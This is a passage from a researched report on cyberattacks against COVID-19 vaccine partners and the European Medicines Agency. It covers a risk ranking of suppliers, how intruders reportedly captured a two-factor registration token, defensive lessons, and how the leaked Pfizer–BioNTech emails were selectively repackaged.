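Fareva is the least documented of the seven cases. The contract manufacturer had agreed to "fill and finish" CureVac's vaccine candidate, that is, to put the finished liquid into vials and prepare them for shipment. CHEManager's *Fareva in Fill & Finish Deal for CureVac Vaccine* (2020) reports that the work would take place at two French sites, Val-de-Reuil and Pau, and would support the production of millions of doses. In the same month, a cyberattack halted production and Fareva sent employees home indefinitely, according to a HackNotice post relaying a report in the French newspaper La Nouvelle République. A newsletter from the Direction Centrale de la Police Judiciaire (2020), the head office of France's criminal investigation police, had a headline saying a cyberattack had "blocked" the company. The newsletter may have relied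 on the same press reports, so it adds only a little evidence. It is unclear whether the stoppage affected the two sites CureVac was going to use.

Even so, the case shows how an attack on a general manufacturer can threaten a vaccine by accident. Fareva also made medicines, including Viagra, for large drug companies, so an attacker could have chosen it for that business without having heard of CureVac.

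### Equipment controls in a university laboratory

In February 2021, Alex Holden, founder of the security company Hold Security, found screenshots that hackers had left on a poorly secured server. The screenshots came from inside the network of Oxford University's Division of Structural Biology (Strubi). They showed what appeared to be controls for the pumps and pressure of laboratory equipment, with the dates 13 and 14 February, according to Silicon UK's *Oxford University Confirms Hack Of Biology Lab Studying Covid-19*. The university told Forbes that the machines purified and prepared biochemical samples, such as proteins, for fundamental research.

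Someone who can change the pressure in a purification machine could ruin samples or damage the machine. No report says the intruders tried to do either. The university said it had contained the problem and that it had not affected clinical research, which took place elsewhere. Its statement to Acharya, Francis and Satter of Reuters confirmed a hack but did not name the laboratory. The National Cyber Security Centre said only that it was aware of the incident and was working to understand its impact.

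Strubi is separate from the Jenner Institute, which developed the Oxford vaccine with AstraZeneca, but headlines about a hacked "Covid lab" made them easy to confuse. ITPro's *Oxford University COVID lab falls victim to hackers* describes Strubi's work as basic science. An intruder there could have learned about the virus, but nothing in the reports suggests they could have accessed the vaccine's design or trial results.

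Holden told Reuters that the hackers were Portuguese speakers in South America who wanted money. He cited references to ransomware and discussions of payouts. His company had been tracking the group, which gives the claim some basis, but neither the university nor the government agency confirmed it. *Oxford University Covid-19 laboratory hacked by cyber gang* (Dissent, 2021) excerpts a Telegraph report of fears that the gang was trying to sell secrets to the highest bidder.

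### A claim of espionage against Indian manufacturers

The Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, was producing the AstraZeneca vaccine for many countries in early 2021 and preparing to make the Novavax one in bulk. On 1 March, Reuters' *Chinese hackers target Indian vaccine makers* (2021) reported a claim by Cyfirma, a security company based in Singapore and Tokyo, that the Chinese state-backed group APT10 had targeted the institute and Bharat Biotech, another Indian manufacturer. Cyfirma's chief executive, Kumar Ritesh, said the hackers wanted intellectual property and had found several of the institute's public servers running weak web software.

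Finding a weak server comes before breaking in, and Cyfirma did not tell Reuters that the group had taken anything. Both manufacturers declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry did not reply. Cyfirma said that India's computer emergency response team had acknowledged the threat. That would mean the team had received the warning, but it would not confirm who was behind the threat.

The claim looks more certain in CFR's *Targeting of Indian vaccine makers* (2021), an entry in a database of state cyber operations kept by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. The entry states that APT10 targeted the two firms for espionage and lists China as the suspected sponsor, but its summary does not mention Cyfirma. A reader who found both the entry and the news report might count them as two sources when there is only one. The claim could still be true, since the Serum Institute was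 an obvious target for industrial espionage. An assessor could have checked its web servers for weaknesses without knowing who else was looking at them.

### Criminal delays and quiet espionage

Governments and large technology companies have described better-supported cases of state espionage. After the July 2020 warnings about Russian hackers, Microsoft announced in November 2020 that it had detected Russian and North Korean state-backed attempts to steal data from leading drug companies and vaccine researchers (CCDCOE, *Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine data modification and leak (2020)*). The attackers in those cases wanted information. Locking the victim's computers would reveal the intrusion and end the spy's access, so espionage often leaves the victim's work undisturbed.

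Extortionists interrupt the victim's work or threaten to expose its data, which is why the confirmed stoppages among the seven cases came from ransomware, except at Fareva, where nobody has publicly explained the attack. ERT's customers lost about two weeks of normal working. A hostile state could have slowed the same trials by locking the same software, and researchers would still have had to switch to pen and paper. For a developer planning how to keep a trial or shipment moving, the attacker's identity matters less than how long the partner will be unable to work.

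State intrusions could be more common at these organisations than this comparison of public cases suggests, because victims notice a locked computer at once but may never notice a spy. Threatpost mentioned suggestions that a state might have been behind the ERT attack, but ERT named no one, and ransomware alone points more to criminals.

Attribution matters more after a theft, because criminals who want payment usually tell the victim what they have, as Maze did, whereas a spy has no reason to. If the data may have gone to a state, the victim has to assume the thief will keep it and use it quietly.

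### The disputed Tardigrade alert

In November 2021, a US non-profit called the Bioeconomy Information Sharing and Analysis Center (BIO-ISAC) announced that an advanced group was attacking biomanufacturers with new malware called Tardigrade. BIO-ISAC had been founded that year to share warnings among biotechnology organisations. According to Threatpost (2021), investigators had found the malware at one large facility in April and at a second in October.

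BIO-ISAC based its alarm mainly on how the malware was supposed to work. Antivirus programs often recognise malicious code by fixed patterns in it. Tardigrade was said to be metamorphic, meaning that it rewrote and recompiled itself so that the pattern kept changing. It was also said to spread through a network without instructions from its operators. BioBright, a BIO-ISAC member that had studied the malware, thought it was a variant of SmokeLoader, a known program that opens a way into a computer and downloads other tools. BioBright said the first signs had been odd ransomware infections in which the attackers showed little interest in being paid, and it thought the ransomware was probably a cover for theft.

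Other analysts objected within a day or so. BIO-ISAC had linked to a sample file on VirusTotal, a website that runs files through many antivirus programs. Vitali Kremez of the security firm Advanced Intel said the file was a component of Cobalt Strike and was unrelated to SmokeLoader, according to a BleepingComputer article reposted by Privacy Ninja. Cobalt Strike is a commercial tool for testing networks that criminals also use widely. CPO Magazine quotes Kremez as saying the file was wrapped in a "typical Conti ransomware group crypter", a program for hiding malicious code. If he was right, the sample looked like the work of ordinary extortionists using familiar tools.

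BioBright's chief executive, Charles Fracchia, told Threatpost that the critics were relying on automatic tools with about 50 per cent confidence. He said his company's own tests had ruled out Cobalt Strike and that other teams had confirmed this, but he did not name them at the time. He was "maybe" 65 per cent confident that the malware may have come from SmokeLoader. That leaves roughly a one-in-three chance that BioBright was wrong about the malware's origin, a lot of doubt for a warning to a whole industry. BioBright also had to clarify that a timeline of attacks in the report did not show this group's work.

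The alert spread quickly despite these doubts. BIO-ISAC's *Tardigrade* (2021) lists a WIRED article on 22 November and an alert from the US health department the next day. The department's alert repeated the description of the malware and cited WIRED and BleepingComputer, so it was not an independent finding. Some coverage was also more specific than the evidence. Threatpost's article opens by calling both victims vaccine manufacturers, although the advisory it quotes refers to a "large biomanufacturing facility", a term that covers much more than vaccines. According to SecurityWeek, BIO-ISAC thought a foreign government might be responsible and saw some evidence pointing to Russia, but made no firm attribution.

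Kremez's objection concerned one file and does not show that the two facilities escaped attack. BIO-ISAC also deserves some credit for linking to a sample that others could examine. But BIO-ISAC suspected an advanced group because of the malware's sophistication, so doubts about the sample weaken that suspicion. Manufacturers could act without settling the argument, because BIO-ISAC recommended separating networks and keeping offline backups, which help against Conti as well as against a state. Replacing equipment or accusing a foreign government would have been harder to justify on this evidence.

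### Ranking the partners

A developer may have dozens of partners but time to examine only a few closely. The cases suggest ranking them by what they hold, how hard they are to replace and who else they serve.

An assessor can find out what a partner holds by imagining two events. In the first, everything on the partner's computers appears online, including records from old projects and other customers. In the second, the partner switches off every computer for two weeks, about as long as ERT's customers were disrupted. The harm can differ greatly between the two. A leak from HMR would hurt its volunteers badly, but a stoppage while it was only on standby would not have delayed any vaccine. BIO-ISAC recommends a similar exercise for manufacturers, a "crown jewels" analysis that biologists and automation specialists help to prepare. Their help matters because an IT department may not know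 which machine or cell culture would take months to replace.

The assessor needs to compare replacement time with how long the developer can wait. Trial staff could switch to paper within days, though they would work somewhat more slowly and less accurately. Moving sterile filling to another factory takes much longer, because the new site must learn the process and satisfy regulators that its batches meet the same standard. The assessor also needs to check the partner's estimate of its own recovery time. Dr Reddy's expected to be back within 24 hours but was still restoring systems six days later. A record of how long the partner's last full restoration from backups took would be better evidence than a forecast.

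A partner with many customers is a better target for extortion, and after an attack its customers have to compete for its attention. If those customers are rival developers, a single theft can expose the secrets of several of them. Shared suppliers can also undermine a backup plan. For example, one trial contractor is a poor backup for another if both depend on ERT's software. But a large partner can usually afford better security, and it may have other sites that can take over the work.

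The ranking below is for a hypothetical developer that relied on all of these organisations in early 2021, while deliveries were under way. The ratings are rough judgements based on the partners' roles, not measurements of their security.

| Partner | Harm from a leak | Harm from a two-week stoppage | Whom else it serves | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serum Institute | High: production methods | High: doses for many countries | Rival vaccine developers | 1 |
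| Fareva | Medium: filling instructions | High: sterile filling is slow to move | Large drug companies | 2 |
| ERT | High: trial data | Medium: paper and backups help | Hundreds of trials | 3 |
| Americold | Low: mostly staff and stock records | High if it stores the doses | Food producers and retailers | 4 |
| Dr Reddy's, as trial partner | Medium: trial plans and results | Medium: the trial may slip | Buyers of its own medicines | 5 |
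| Hammersmith Medicines Research | High for volunteers, low for the vaccine | Low while on standby | Other drug developers | 6 |
| Oxford's structural biology laboratory | Medium: unpublished research | Low: far from production | Other researchers | 7 |

An assessor who put volunteers' privacy ahead of speed would move HMR close to the top. The ranking also changes as a vaccine progresses. Americold would have ranked near the bottom before deliveries began, and the university laboratory would have ranked much higher while the vaccine was still being designed. An assessor therefore needs to redo the ranking at each stage. Leaks and stoppages also need separate lists if different people are responsible for preventing them.

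An assessor can use the ranking to decide which partners to examine first, but still needs to check how well each one is protected. In March 2021, Americold's lawyers wrote that the company had strengthened its security after the ransomware attack. Americold later told current and former employees that intruders had got in again on 26 April 2023, deployed malware and removed data. The second attack may have used a different weakness, but a developer relying on the 2021 letter could not have known which weaknesses the company had fixed. The developer could have asked for the results of an independent test done after the repairs.

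## How the European Medicines Agency was breached

The attack on EMA led to a confirmed theft of documents about a COVID-19 vaccine, which none of the attacks on manufacturers, trial contractors and laboratories did. EMA published a short announcement and six numbered updates, which describe what kind of documents the intruders obtained but not how they got in. The account of the method comes from German and Dutch journalists, who relied largely on unnamed people close to the investigation.

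### What EMA announced

EMA disclosed the attack on 9 December 2020. It said it could give no details during the investigation, and it did not say when the intruders had first got in, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The next day its head, Emer Cooke, told a European Parliament committee that EMA had been the subject of an attack "over the last couple of weeks". SecurityWeek took this to mean that the attack had lasted two weeks, but Cooke may have meant only that EMA had been dealing with it for about that long.

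In its first update, EMA confirmed that the intruders had reached "a limited number of documents" belonging to third parties. In the second, EMA said it had hired a specialist company to support the investigation and help with extra security measures. The third update came on 22 December, the day after EMA recommended the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine (Reuters, *European medicines regulator says cyberattack limited to one IT application*, 2020). The investigation had found that the breach affected only one IT application and that the intruders had mainly targeted data on COVID-19 medicines and vaccines. EMA had told the companies it knew were affected and promised to notify any others it identified later.

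EMA's three updates in January 2021 were mainly about the leak. In the first, on 12 January, EMA also said it would keep notifying people whose personal data the intruders might have accessed, according to Business Insurance's *Some data from cyberattack leaked online EU drugs regulator*. On 15 January, EMA said the leaked emails, including the manipulated ones, were from November. The sixth update, on 25 January, briefly described the manipulation.

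EMA did not name the "one IT application" in these updates, but a single application, such as an email system or a document store, can hold much of an agency's work. The sixth update mentions material from several users and mailboxes, so the intruders had seen more than one employee's correspondence.

### What the companies lost

Pfizer and BioNTech learned on 9 December that the intruders had accessed "some documents" relating to their regulatory submission. BioNTech's *Statement Regarding Cyber Attack on European Medicines Agency* (2020) does not specify how many documents or which parts of the submission they included. BioNTech said it did not know of any trial participants being identified from the data.

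Moderna learned five days later that the intruders had accessed certain documents from its "pre-submission discussions" with EMA, according to its *Statement on Cyberattack on the European Medicines Agency* (2020), dated 14 December. Moderna could be firmer than its competitors about trial participants, because its submission had contained no information that identified them. Like the other companies, it had found no sign of a break-in at its own systems.

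Neither statement helps a developer plan much, because how it should prepare depends on what was stolen. A company that knows what a thief has can prepare for a competitor to use its manufacturing limits, or for embarrassing questions about its correspondence. EMA may have told the companies more in private.

### The alarm on 1 December

EMA noticed the intrusion eight days before announcing it, according to *Cyberattacke auf die EMA* (Flade and Tanriverdi, 2020), a report for the German public broadcasters WDR and BR. Early on 1 December, someone used the account of an employee who was working from home to open Active Directory, the Microsoft service that controls what each user of a network is allowed to do. An intruder can use it to work out which accounts are worth taking over next. The access set off an alarm because it happened in the middle of the night. When colleagues questioned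 the employee the next day, it became clear that he was not responsible.

DutchNews.nl's *EMA hack was a targeted attack by foreign power, NOS source claims* (2020) describes the breach similarly, relying partly on a source of the Dutch broadcaster NOS. It says a staff member's account had logged in at unusual times and the intruders had bypassed two-step verification, though it was unclear how.

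Flade and Tanriverdi report that further checks found the intruders had been in large parts of the system and could see many files. This seems to conflict with EMA's third update, published five days after their article, which refers to only one application. The investigators may have narrowed their estimate by then. EMA may also have been describing where the intruders took data from, and the journalists how far they could move within the system.

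According to the same article, EMA apparently did not keep comprehensive records of who had opened what, which was one reason nobody yet knew exactly what the intruders had seen. If that is right, EMA's "limited number of documents" covers only the documents it could trace, and the true number may be higher.

### De Volkskrant's account of the method

On 6 March 2021 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant published a fuller account, citing sources close to the investigation. According to a summary of that account by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, the intruders first sent spear-phishing emails to selected EMA employees, posing as their colleagues. The emails installed malware that let the intruders intercept email traffic. They still could not log in to the internal network, because EMA protected it with two-step verification.

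In the intercepted email, the intruders noticed a zip file containing a token for a new user. EMA employees used such tokens to link a phone app to their accounts, and the app then produced the codes they needed to log in. The intruders linked the token to their own device. They then logged in for more than a month without anyone noticing, and hid the internet addresses they connected from.

If the alarm of 1 December ended the intruders' access, they had been inside since the end of October or earlier. They would have been able to follow most of the Pfizer–BioNTech review, which EMA had opened on 6 October, and all of the Moderna review up to that point. On de Volkskrant's dates, they had been reading the regulator's files for weeks by the end of November. Flade and Tanriverdi report that at that time Germany's federal criminal police were warning in an internal paper of possible state-directed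 attacks on vaccine developers and manufacturers.

The German and Dutch reports do not fully match. One describes the account of an employee working from home, and the other describes a token for a new user. The employee and the new user could be the same person, such as a recent recruit, or the intruders could have used more than one account.

### Why intercepting the registration defeats the second check

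The published accounts do not name the app that EMA used, but apps of this kind commonly work from a shared secret. The server creates a long random number, K, and passes it to the user's phone once, at registration. From then on the phone and the server each combine K with the current time, T, and put them through the same one-way calculation:

code = f(K, T)

T usually changes every 30 seconds, and the code changes with it. A thief who sees one code can use it only briefly and cannot work out K from it, but someone who has K can calculate every future code on any phone.

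The registration token is what gives the phone its K, either directly or by letting the phone fetch it. On de Volkskrant's account, the attack would then have run as follows:

1. EMA's IT staff set up an account and emailed the registration token to its user.
2. The intruders copied the token from the intercepted email.
3. They entered it into the app on their own phone. The server accepted the phone, because the token was the only proof it asked for.
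4. They logged in with the user's password and a correct code.

The malware presumably ran on the computer of someone who had already logged in, so it could read email without passing the second check. None of the accounts explains how the intruders obtained the password in step 4. They may have found it in the email too, since organisations often email new users their first password.

Two-step verification protects an account only if the two proofs can't be stolen from the same place. EMA emailed the token, so the second proof was only as secure as its email, which the intruders had already broken into. On this account, the codes worked as intended and the weakness was in how EMA gave out the right to generate them, though the Reuters report of de Volkskrant's story refers to "flaws" in EMA's two-step verification.

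If the token worked only once, the employee might have noticed a problem, because their own attempt to register would have failed after the intruders had used it. They would then probably have called the IT helpdesk. If the token worked repeatedly, both phones would have produced valid codes and the employee would have seen nothing wrong.

### What EMA has confirmed

In response to de Volkskrant's claims in March 2021, EMA said only that a criminal investigation was under way and that it was cooperating. The table gives its public position at that time.

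| Claim | Source | EMA's position |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders accessed companies' documents, mainly about COVID-19 products | EMA | Confirmed |
| The breach affected one IT application | EMA | Confirmed, without naming the application |
| Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna documents were among them | The companies | EMA informed the companies |
| An alarm exposed the intrusion on 1 December | Flade and Tanriverdi | Not confirmed |
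| Intruders phished staff and captured a registration token | De Volkskrant | Not confirmed |
| They had access for more than a month | De Volkskrant | Not confirmed; Cooke spoke of "the last couple of weeks" |
| Russian and Chinese services were responsible | De Volkskrant | Declined to comment |

The account of the token is plausible. It explains how the intruders got past two-step verification, which DutchNews.nl had called unclear in December, and it is more specific than a source would need just to blame a foreign government. But it comes only from one newspaper's anonymous sources. A security team can still safely act on it, because the weakness it describes is real whether or not EMA's intruders used it.

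### Russia, China or both?

De Volkskrant's sources described two separate intrusions. Chinese spies targeted EMA in the first half of 2020 and got in by hacking a German university's systems, according to *Russian, Chinese hackers targeted Europe drug regulator*, The Health Master's repost of the Reuters story. A Russian intelligence agency followed later in the year and got past the two-step verification. CCDCOE's entry treats the two intrusions as one, with both countries' agencies listed as those who "were behind the attack". The distinction matters because the leaked emails date from November 2020, so an intruder who was inside only in the first half of the year could not have taken them.

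The case against China is the weaker of the two. The Reuters story does not say what the Chinese group took or how the investigators identified it. The route is believable because EMA works with many outside experts, so a message or connection from a university would not look unusual.

Several accounts suggest that a state was responsible for the later intrusion. Flade and Tanriverdi reported in December that the Dutch authorities suspected state hackers because of the methods and malware used, although it was unclear which state. NOS's source also thought a foreign government was likely responsible. But all of these sources, including de Volkskrant's, may have been passing on the view of the same Dutch investigators, in which case the reports amount to one judgement. The Reuters story and Gizmodo's *Chinese and Russian Hackers Reportedly Stole Vaccine Data from European Drug Regulator* add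 no evidence, because both attribute the claim to de Volkskrant. Reuters tried to reach the law enforcement agencies but could not.

The method alone does not indicate that a state was responsible. Criminals also pose as colleagues and read stolen email, and anyone patient enough to go through the messages could have recognised a registration token. The malware might be better evidence if it matched tools a known group had used elsewhere, but the journalists' accounts include no sample or server address that an outside analyst could check.

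Other arguments for Russian involvement are weak. CCDCOE lists the warnings of July and November 2020 about Russian attacks on vaccine researchers, which show that Russia was interested in such targets, but not who breached EMA. Some press reports pointed to Russia because the documents had appeared on RuTor, a Russian site, but a thief of any nationality could have posted them there. In December 2020, the Netherlands expelled two Russian diplomats for spying. DW's *Netherlands expels 2 Russian diplomats for spying* also mentions the EMA attack, but says there was no evidence of a link.

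Neither Russia's nor China's foreign ministry gave Reuters an immediate comment on de Volkskrant's report. Russia has repeatedly denied such accusations, and China has said it opposes all cyberattacks. A Russian service remains the leading suspect for the later intrusion, but the public evidence is much weaker than for APT29, where three governments publicly backed the attribution.

### Why purchase volumes would interest an intruder

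De Volkskrant's sources said the alleged Russian hackers mainly wanted to know which countries would use the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine and how much they would buy. CCDCOE's entry adds that they were less interested in the vaccine itself, and suggests that Russia could have used the information to sell its own vaccines. Russia was marketing Sputnik V abroad at the time, and the information could have helped it find buyers among countries that had ordered too few doses or would receive them late.

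EMA is an odd place to look for such information because it assesses vaccines and does not buy them. Its staff did correspond with the European Commission and national agencies, and they knew when each vaccine was likely to be approved, which determines when deliveries can start. But an intruder who wanted contracts and prices would have done better to target the Commission or a health ministry.

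NOS's source said the intruders were instead interested in research data, the approval procedure and the people involved in vaccine research. Both accounts could be true if the intruders searched for several things. But investigators usually infer an intruder's interests from search terms and opened files, and EMA reportedly lacked comprehensive records of access. De Volkskrant's claim that the intruders were interested in purchases could therefore be based on evidence of only a small part of what they did.

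The leak is also hard to explain as commercial espionage, because a spy who wants to keep learning about a rival's sales has good reason to stay quiet. But once the breach was discovered, the intruders may have had no access left to protect, and publishing the documents could still damage a competitor's vaccine. They could also have passed the documents to someone else.

The Dutch Ministry of Health's *Hack & Leak EMA ondermijnt vertrouwen Nederlanders in vaccins vooralsnog niet*, an analyst's note written around the end of January 2021 and published by the Dutch government, drew its conclusions from the leak alone. The analyst thought that money was not the motive, or not the only one, and that if someone had manipulated the documents, the obvious aim was to discredit EMA and the products it assesses. Discrediting authorities fits the methods of state actors, the analyst wrote, but nobody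 could yet say with certainty who was responsible.

### What official bodies have said about the outcome

EMA said throughout that the attack had not delayed its assessments, and it did decide on the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 21 December, as planned. EMA's announcement of its 2021 annual report lists work to strengthen its IT security after the attack among the year's activities.

The official record contains much less about who was responsible. The Dutch analyst hoped that the police investigation might identify the culprit. The European Court of Auditors' *Cybersecurity of EU institutions, bodies and agencies* (February 2022), published more than a year after the disclosure, cited the EMA attack as an example of a significant incident but did not attribute it to anyone. A risk assessment should therefore not present De Volkskrant's attribution as an official finding.

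### How well prepared EU bodies were

The auditors surveyed 65 EU institutions, bodies and agencies and examined seven of them more closely, but EMA was not one of the seven. The published percentages show how common several of the weaknesses described in accounts of the EMA intrusion were among EU bodies, but not how well EMA itself did. The auditors concluded that the EU bodies as a whole were not prepared for the threats they faced.

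Only 55 per cent of the bodies had run a simulated phishing campaign in the previous five years, and only 29 per cent had mandatory security training for managers responsible for IT systems containing sensitive information. More than 20 per cent had no encrypted email service, and those that had one often found that it did not work with other bodies' services. In five years, a quarter had carried out neither a penetration test nor a "red team" exercise, both of which test defences by simulating an attack.

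EMA's alarm reportedly went off at night. Only 35 of the 65 bodies had an IT officer reachable outside working hours. CERT-EU, the EU's shared emergency response team, also lacked the resources to work around the clock, although almost half of the bodies depended on it or on other outside providers during incidents.

The survey results may be too favourable, because the bodies assessed themselves. The auditors asked the seven for written standards or other evidence of the controls they claimed to have, and received it for only 62 per cent of them. The auditors found that some of the undocumented controls did exist, so the missing paperwork does not prove that the claims were false.

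The number of significant incidents CERT-EU handled also rose, from one in 2018 to 13 in 2020 and 17 in 2021. Some bodies did not tell it about serious incidents promptly, and nothing in their agreement with CERT-EU could force them to. One body did not tell CERT-EU at all about a very sophisticated attack that affected at least six bodies, so CERT-EU lacked intelligence it could have used to help others facing the same threat.

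### The rules that followed

At the time of the EMA attack, EU bodies each set their own security requirements, and the main EU cybersecurity law of 2016 did not apply to them. The auditors recommended common binding rules. The EU adopted them in December 2023 as Regulation 2023/2841, which came into force in January 2024 and covers EMA.

Under the regulation, each body's senior management must approve a framework for managing cyber risks. Each body must also assess the maturity of its security at least every two years and draw up a plan to improve it. A body that discovers a significant incident must send CERT-EU an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A board drawn from the EU bodies monitors compliance.

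The regulation also makes multi-factor authentication (logins that require two or more proofs of identity) the norm. EMA already had this in 2020, so the requirement would not have kept the intruders out unless EMA had also changed how it registered devices. The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines apply to reports to CERT-EU, not to warnings for companies whose documents a regulator holds. A developer that wants to be warned by a set deadline would have to agree one with the regulator.

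### Where EMA could have stopped or noticed the intruders

The spear-phishing emails were EMA's first opportunity to catch the attack. A mail server can label messages from outside the organisation, which helps staff recognise an outsider posing as a colleague. The label does not help if the message comes from a colleague's real account, and it is unclear from reports of the breach whether the intruders used one. Security software on the employees' computers might have caught the malware, but attackers who choose their victims carefully often test their tools against common security products first.

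A safer way of registering devices would have been the most cost-effective defence. IT staff could have handed over the token in person, or shown it on a video call after checking the employee's face against a staff photograph. The video call was more realistic in 2020, when so many employees were at home. A token that expired after ten minutes would have left the intruders little time to find it. Encrypting the email would have helped only if the malware could not read messages after the recipient had opened them. Physical security keys alone would not have solved the problem, because an intruder who can register a phone may also be able to register a key.

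EMA could also have checked each registration afterwards by calling the employee on a known number and asking whether they had just linked a phone. Such a call takes a minute or two. An automatic email would have been a poor substitute, because the intruders were reading the email.

Once the intruders had a working device, their logins looked legitimate in most respects. EMA could have refused connections from computers it had not issued, so that a stolen password and a valid code would not have been enough. It could also have monitored for logins at unusual hours. The alarm of 1 December shows that EMA had some monitoring of this kind, but de Volkskrant's sources say the intruders had already gone unnoticed for over a month. They may have kept to office hours until then, or EMA may not have acted on earlier warnings.

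Tighter access rights would have reduced the loss even without earlier detection. If each account could open only the reviews its owner was working on, a compromised account would have exposed fewer companies. With complete access records, EMA could also have told BioNTech and Moderna exactly which documents the intruders opened.

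## What was altered in the leaked Pfizer–BioNTech documents, and what was true

The files stolen from EMA recorded a real manufacturing problem. Some early commercial batches of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine contained less intact mRNA, the vaccine's active ingredient, than the batches used in trials. Whoever released the files gave them titles alleging fraud. EMA then said that the perpetrators had "manipulated" some of the correspondence, and many news outlets took this to mean that someone had falsified vaccine data. EMA did not say this in either of its two statements about the manipulation, and in the second it confirmed that the individual emails were authentic.

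### How the files came out

Stolen data may have reached hacking forums as early as 31 December 2020, according to a claim repeated in Porter's *Pfizer COVID-19 vaccine data leaked by hackers*. FDAnews' *Hacked Documents on COVID-19 Vaccines Were 'Manipulated,' EMA Says* reports that on 11 January 2021 the Italian security company Yarix announced it had found 50 files about the vaccine's authorisation on the dark web, which can only be reached with special software. Mezher's *Cyberattack* (2021) puts the size of the post at more than 33 megabytes. EMA confirmed the leak on 12 January.

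Patnaik and Hordijk (2021), two journalists who examined the files, give a later date. In *The European Medicines Agency's COVID-19 Vaccine Leaks*, they write that the files appeared on 13 January on RaidForums, an English-language forum for stolen databases, and on the Russian marketplace RuTor. The leak must have started earlier, because EMA had already confirmed it, but 13 January may be the date of particular posts.

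Patnaik and Hordijk counted nearly 900 pages, including about 20 email exchanges between EMA officials from mid to late November. *The EMA covid-19 data leak* (Tinari, 2021), an investigation published in March by the medical journal BMJ, gives the size as more than 40 megabytes. The different sizes suggest that more than one package circulated, so a finding about one copy may not hold for another. Bitdefender's *Pfizer and BioNTech COVID-19 documents stolen in EMA cyberattack* says that BleepingComputer, a security news site, found a package containing screenshots of emails, reviewers' comments, Word documents, PDFs and PowerPoint presentations.

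One dark web post was titled "Astonishing fraud! Evil Pfffizer! Fake vaccines!", according to Pharmaceutical Processing World's *Cybercriminals manipulated COVID-19 vaccine files before sharing them*. Patnaik and Hordijk quote another title, "BIG DATA SCAM of Pfizer's vaccines".

Someone also emailed copies to journalists and academics around the world. The messages came from anonymous accounts, and most attempts to start a conversation with the senders failed, according to Tinari. An email to a medical journalist could bring the files to doctors and patients with the journalist's reputation behind them, while a forum post mainly reaches people who are already looking for stolen data.

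### EMA's two statements

On 15 January 2021, EMA said that the perpetrators had manipulated some of the correspondence before publication "in a way which could undermine trust in vaccines". Research Professional News' *European Medicines Agency insists regulatory process was not rushed* pointed out that EMA did not explain what they had manipulated or how. EMA's statement left open whether they had changed a percentage, reworded an email or invented one.

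EMA disclosed more to reporters who asked about the contents. A spokesperson first told Patnaik and Hordijk's team that EMA would not verify the documents. But when it answered the team's questions about the vaccine's quality, EMA acknowledged that the leaked emails reflected real discussions.

EMA gave a fuller public explanation on 25 January, according to Patnaik and Hordijk. That date fits Nadkar's Reuters report that EMA issued the statement on a Monday. EMA said that individual emails were authentic, but that the perpetrators had selected and combined data from different users, created screenshots from several folders and mailboxes, and added titles. It also said that not all the documents had appeared in their complete, original form.

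| What the perpetrators might have done | EMA on 15 January | EMA on 25 January |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or reworded emails | Left open by "manipulated" | Individual emails are authentic |
| Combined material from different users | Not mentioned | Confirmed |
| Made screenshots from several mailboxes | Not mentioned | Confirmed |
| Added titles | Not mentioned | Confirmed |
| Published only parts of documents | Not mentioned | Some documents were incomplete or not in their original form |
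| Changed figures in reports or slides | Left open | Not mentioned |

Real emails can mislead when combined, even if every word is true. On 19 November, for example, an EMA official described a call with a European commissioner as "rather tense", because the Commission wanted the vaccines approved quickly. On 23 November, another email raised the problem with the mRNA. Putting the two side by side under the title "fraud" could suggest that EMA had ignored a defect because of political pressure, although neither email contains that claim. This pairing is hypothetical, because EMA did not describe any particular screenshot.

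EMA's confirmation that the emails were authentic is fairly strong evidence, because EMA could have dismissed the leak more easily if they had been fake. Its account of the manipulation is harder to check, because EMA published no originals next to the leaked versions and its assurance covers emails, not every report and presentation in the package. The case is a borderline example of what Citizen Lab calls a tainted leak, because the perpetrators changed how the material looked and what surrounded it, but EMA has not said that they changed the wording of any email.

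### How news reports blurred the difference

EMA's statement of 15 January said that "some of the correspondence" had been manipulated. The headline of Euronews' *Hacked COVID-19 vaccine documents were 'manipulated' before release on internet* (2021) applied this to the vaccine documents as a whole, and AP's *EU regulator* opened in much the same way. DW's *Hackers 'manipulated' stolen COVID vaccine papers* (2021) said the hackers had "altered" the documents.

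Other reports went further and said that the perpetrators had changed the vaccine data. Computer Weekly's *Criminals fiddled stolen Covid-19 vaccine data to damage trust* said that investigators had found this, and TechTarget's *COVID-19 Vaccine Data Manipulated Before Leak to Impair Public Trust* made a similar claim. *Hackers leaked altered Pfizer data to sabotage trust in vaccines* (Dissent, 2021) excerpts a BleepingComputer passage that called some of the stolen data "doctored".

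Officials contributed to the confusion. Patnaik and Hordijk report that at a briefing on 15 January, Commission spokesman Stefan De Keersmaecker quoted EMA's sentence about correspondence correctly, but then said that some of the "documents" seemed to have been manipulated and needed to be treated with the utmost care.

"Vaccine data" usually means laboratory measurements or trial results, so a reader who believed that hackers had altered the data could reasonably have concluded that the low mRNA percentages were invented. EMA's published report confirms the drop. If EMA knew by 15 January that the emails were real, it could have prevented much of this misunderstanding by saying so that day.

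The explanation of 25 January did not fully correct the earlier reports. Tinari quoted it accurately in March but introduced it with the words "partially doctored", and pharmaphorum's *Regulators questioned integrity of Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine, leaked files show* then repeated those words. CCDCOE's reference entry still calls the documents "altered", although it also quotes EMA's confirmation that the individual emails were authentic.

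### What intact mRNA is

The vaccine delivers messenger RNA (mRNA), a long molecule that carries the instructions for making the coronavirus's spike protein. Cells use these instructions to make the protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it. The molecule has a chemical cap at one end and a tail at the other, and a cell needs both to use it properly. A broken or shortened strand usually can't produce the complete protein.

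Fragments form when water or enzymes break the strands, or when the copying process that makes them stops too early, as *mRNA vaccine quality analysis using RNA sequencing* explains. Manufacturers therefore measure integrity, which is roughly:

integrity (%) = full-length RNA ÷ all RNA × 100

The test for the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine was capillary gel electrophoresis, which sorts the strands by size. Percentages from different tests are not directly comparable. For example, *mRNA vaccine quality analysis using RNA sequencing* describes an unrelated test RNA in which 77 per cent of the material was close to the expected length, but only 58.2 per cent of the sequenced strands were complete.

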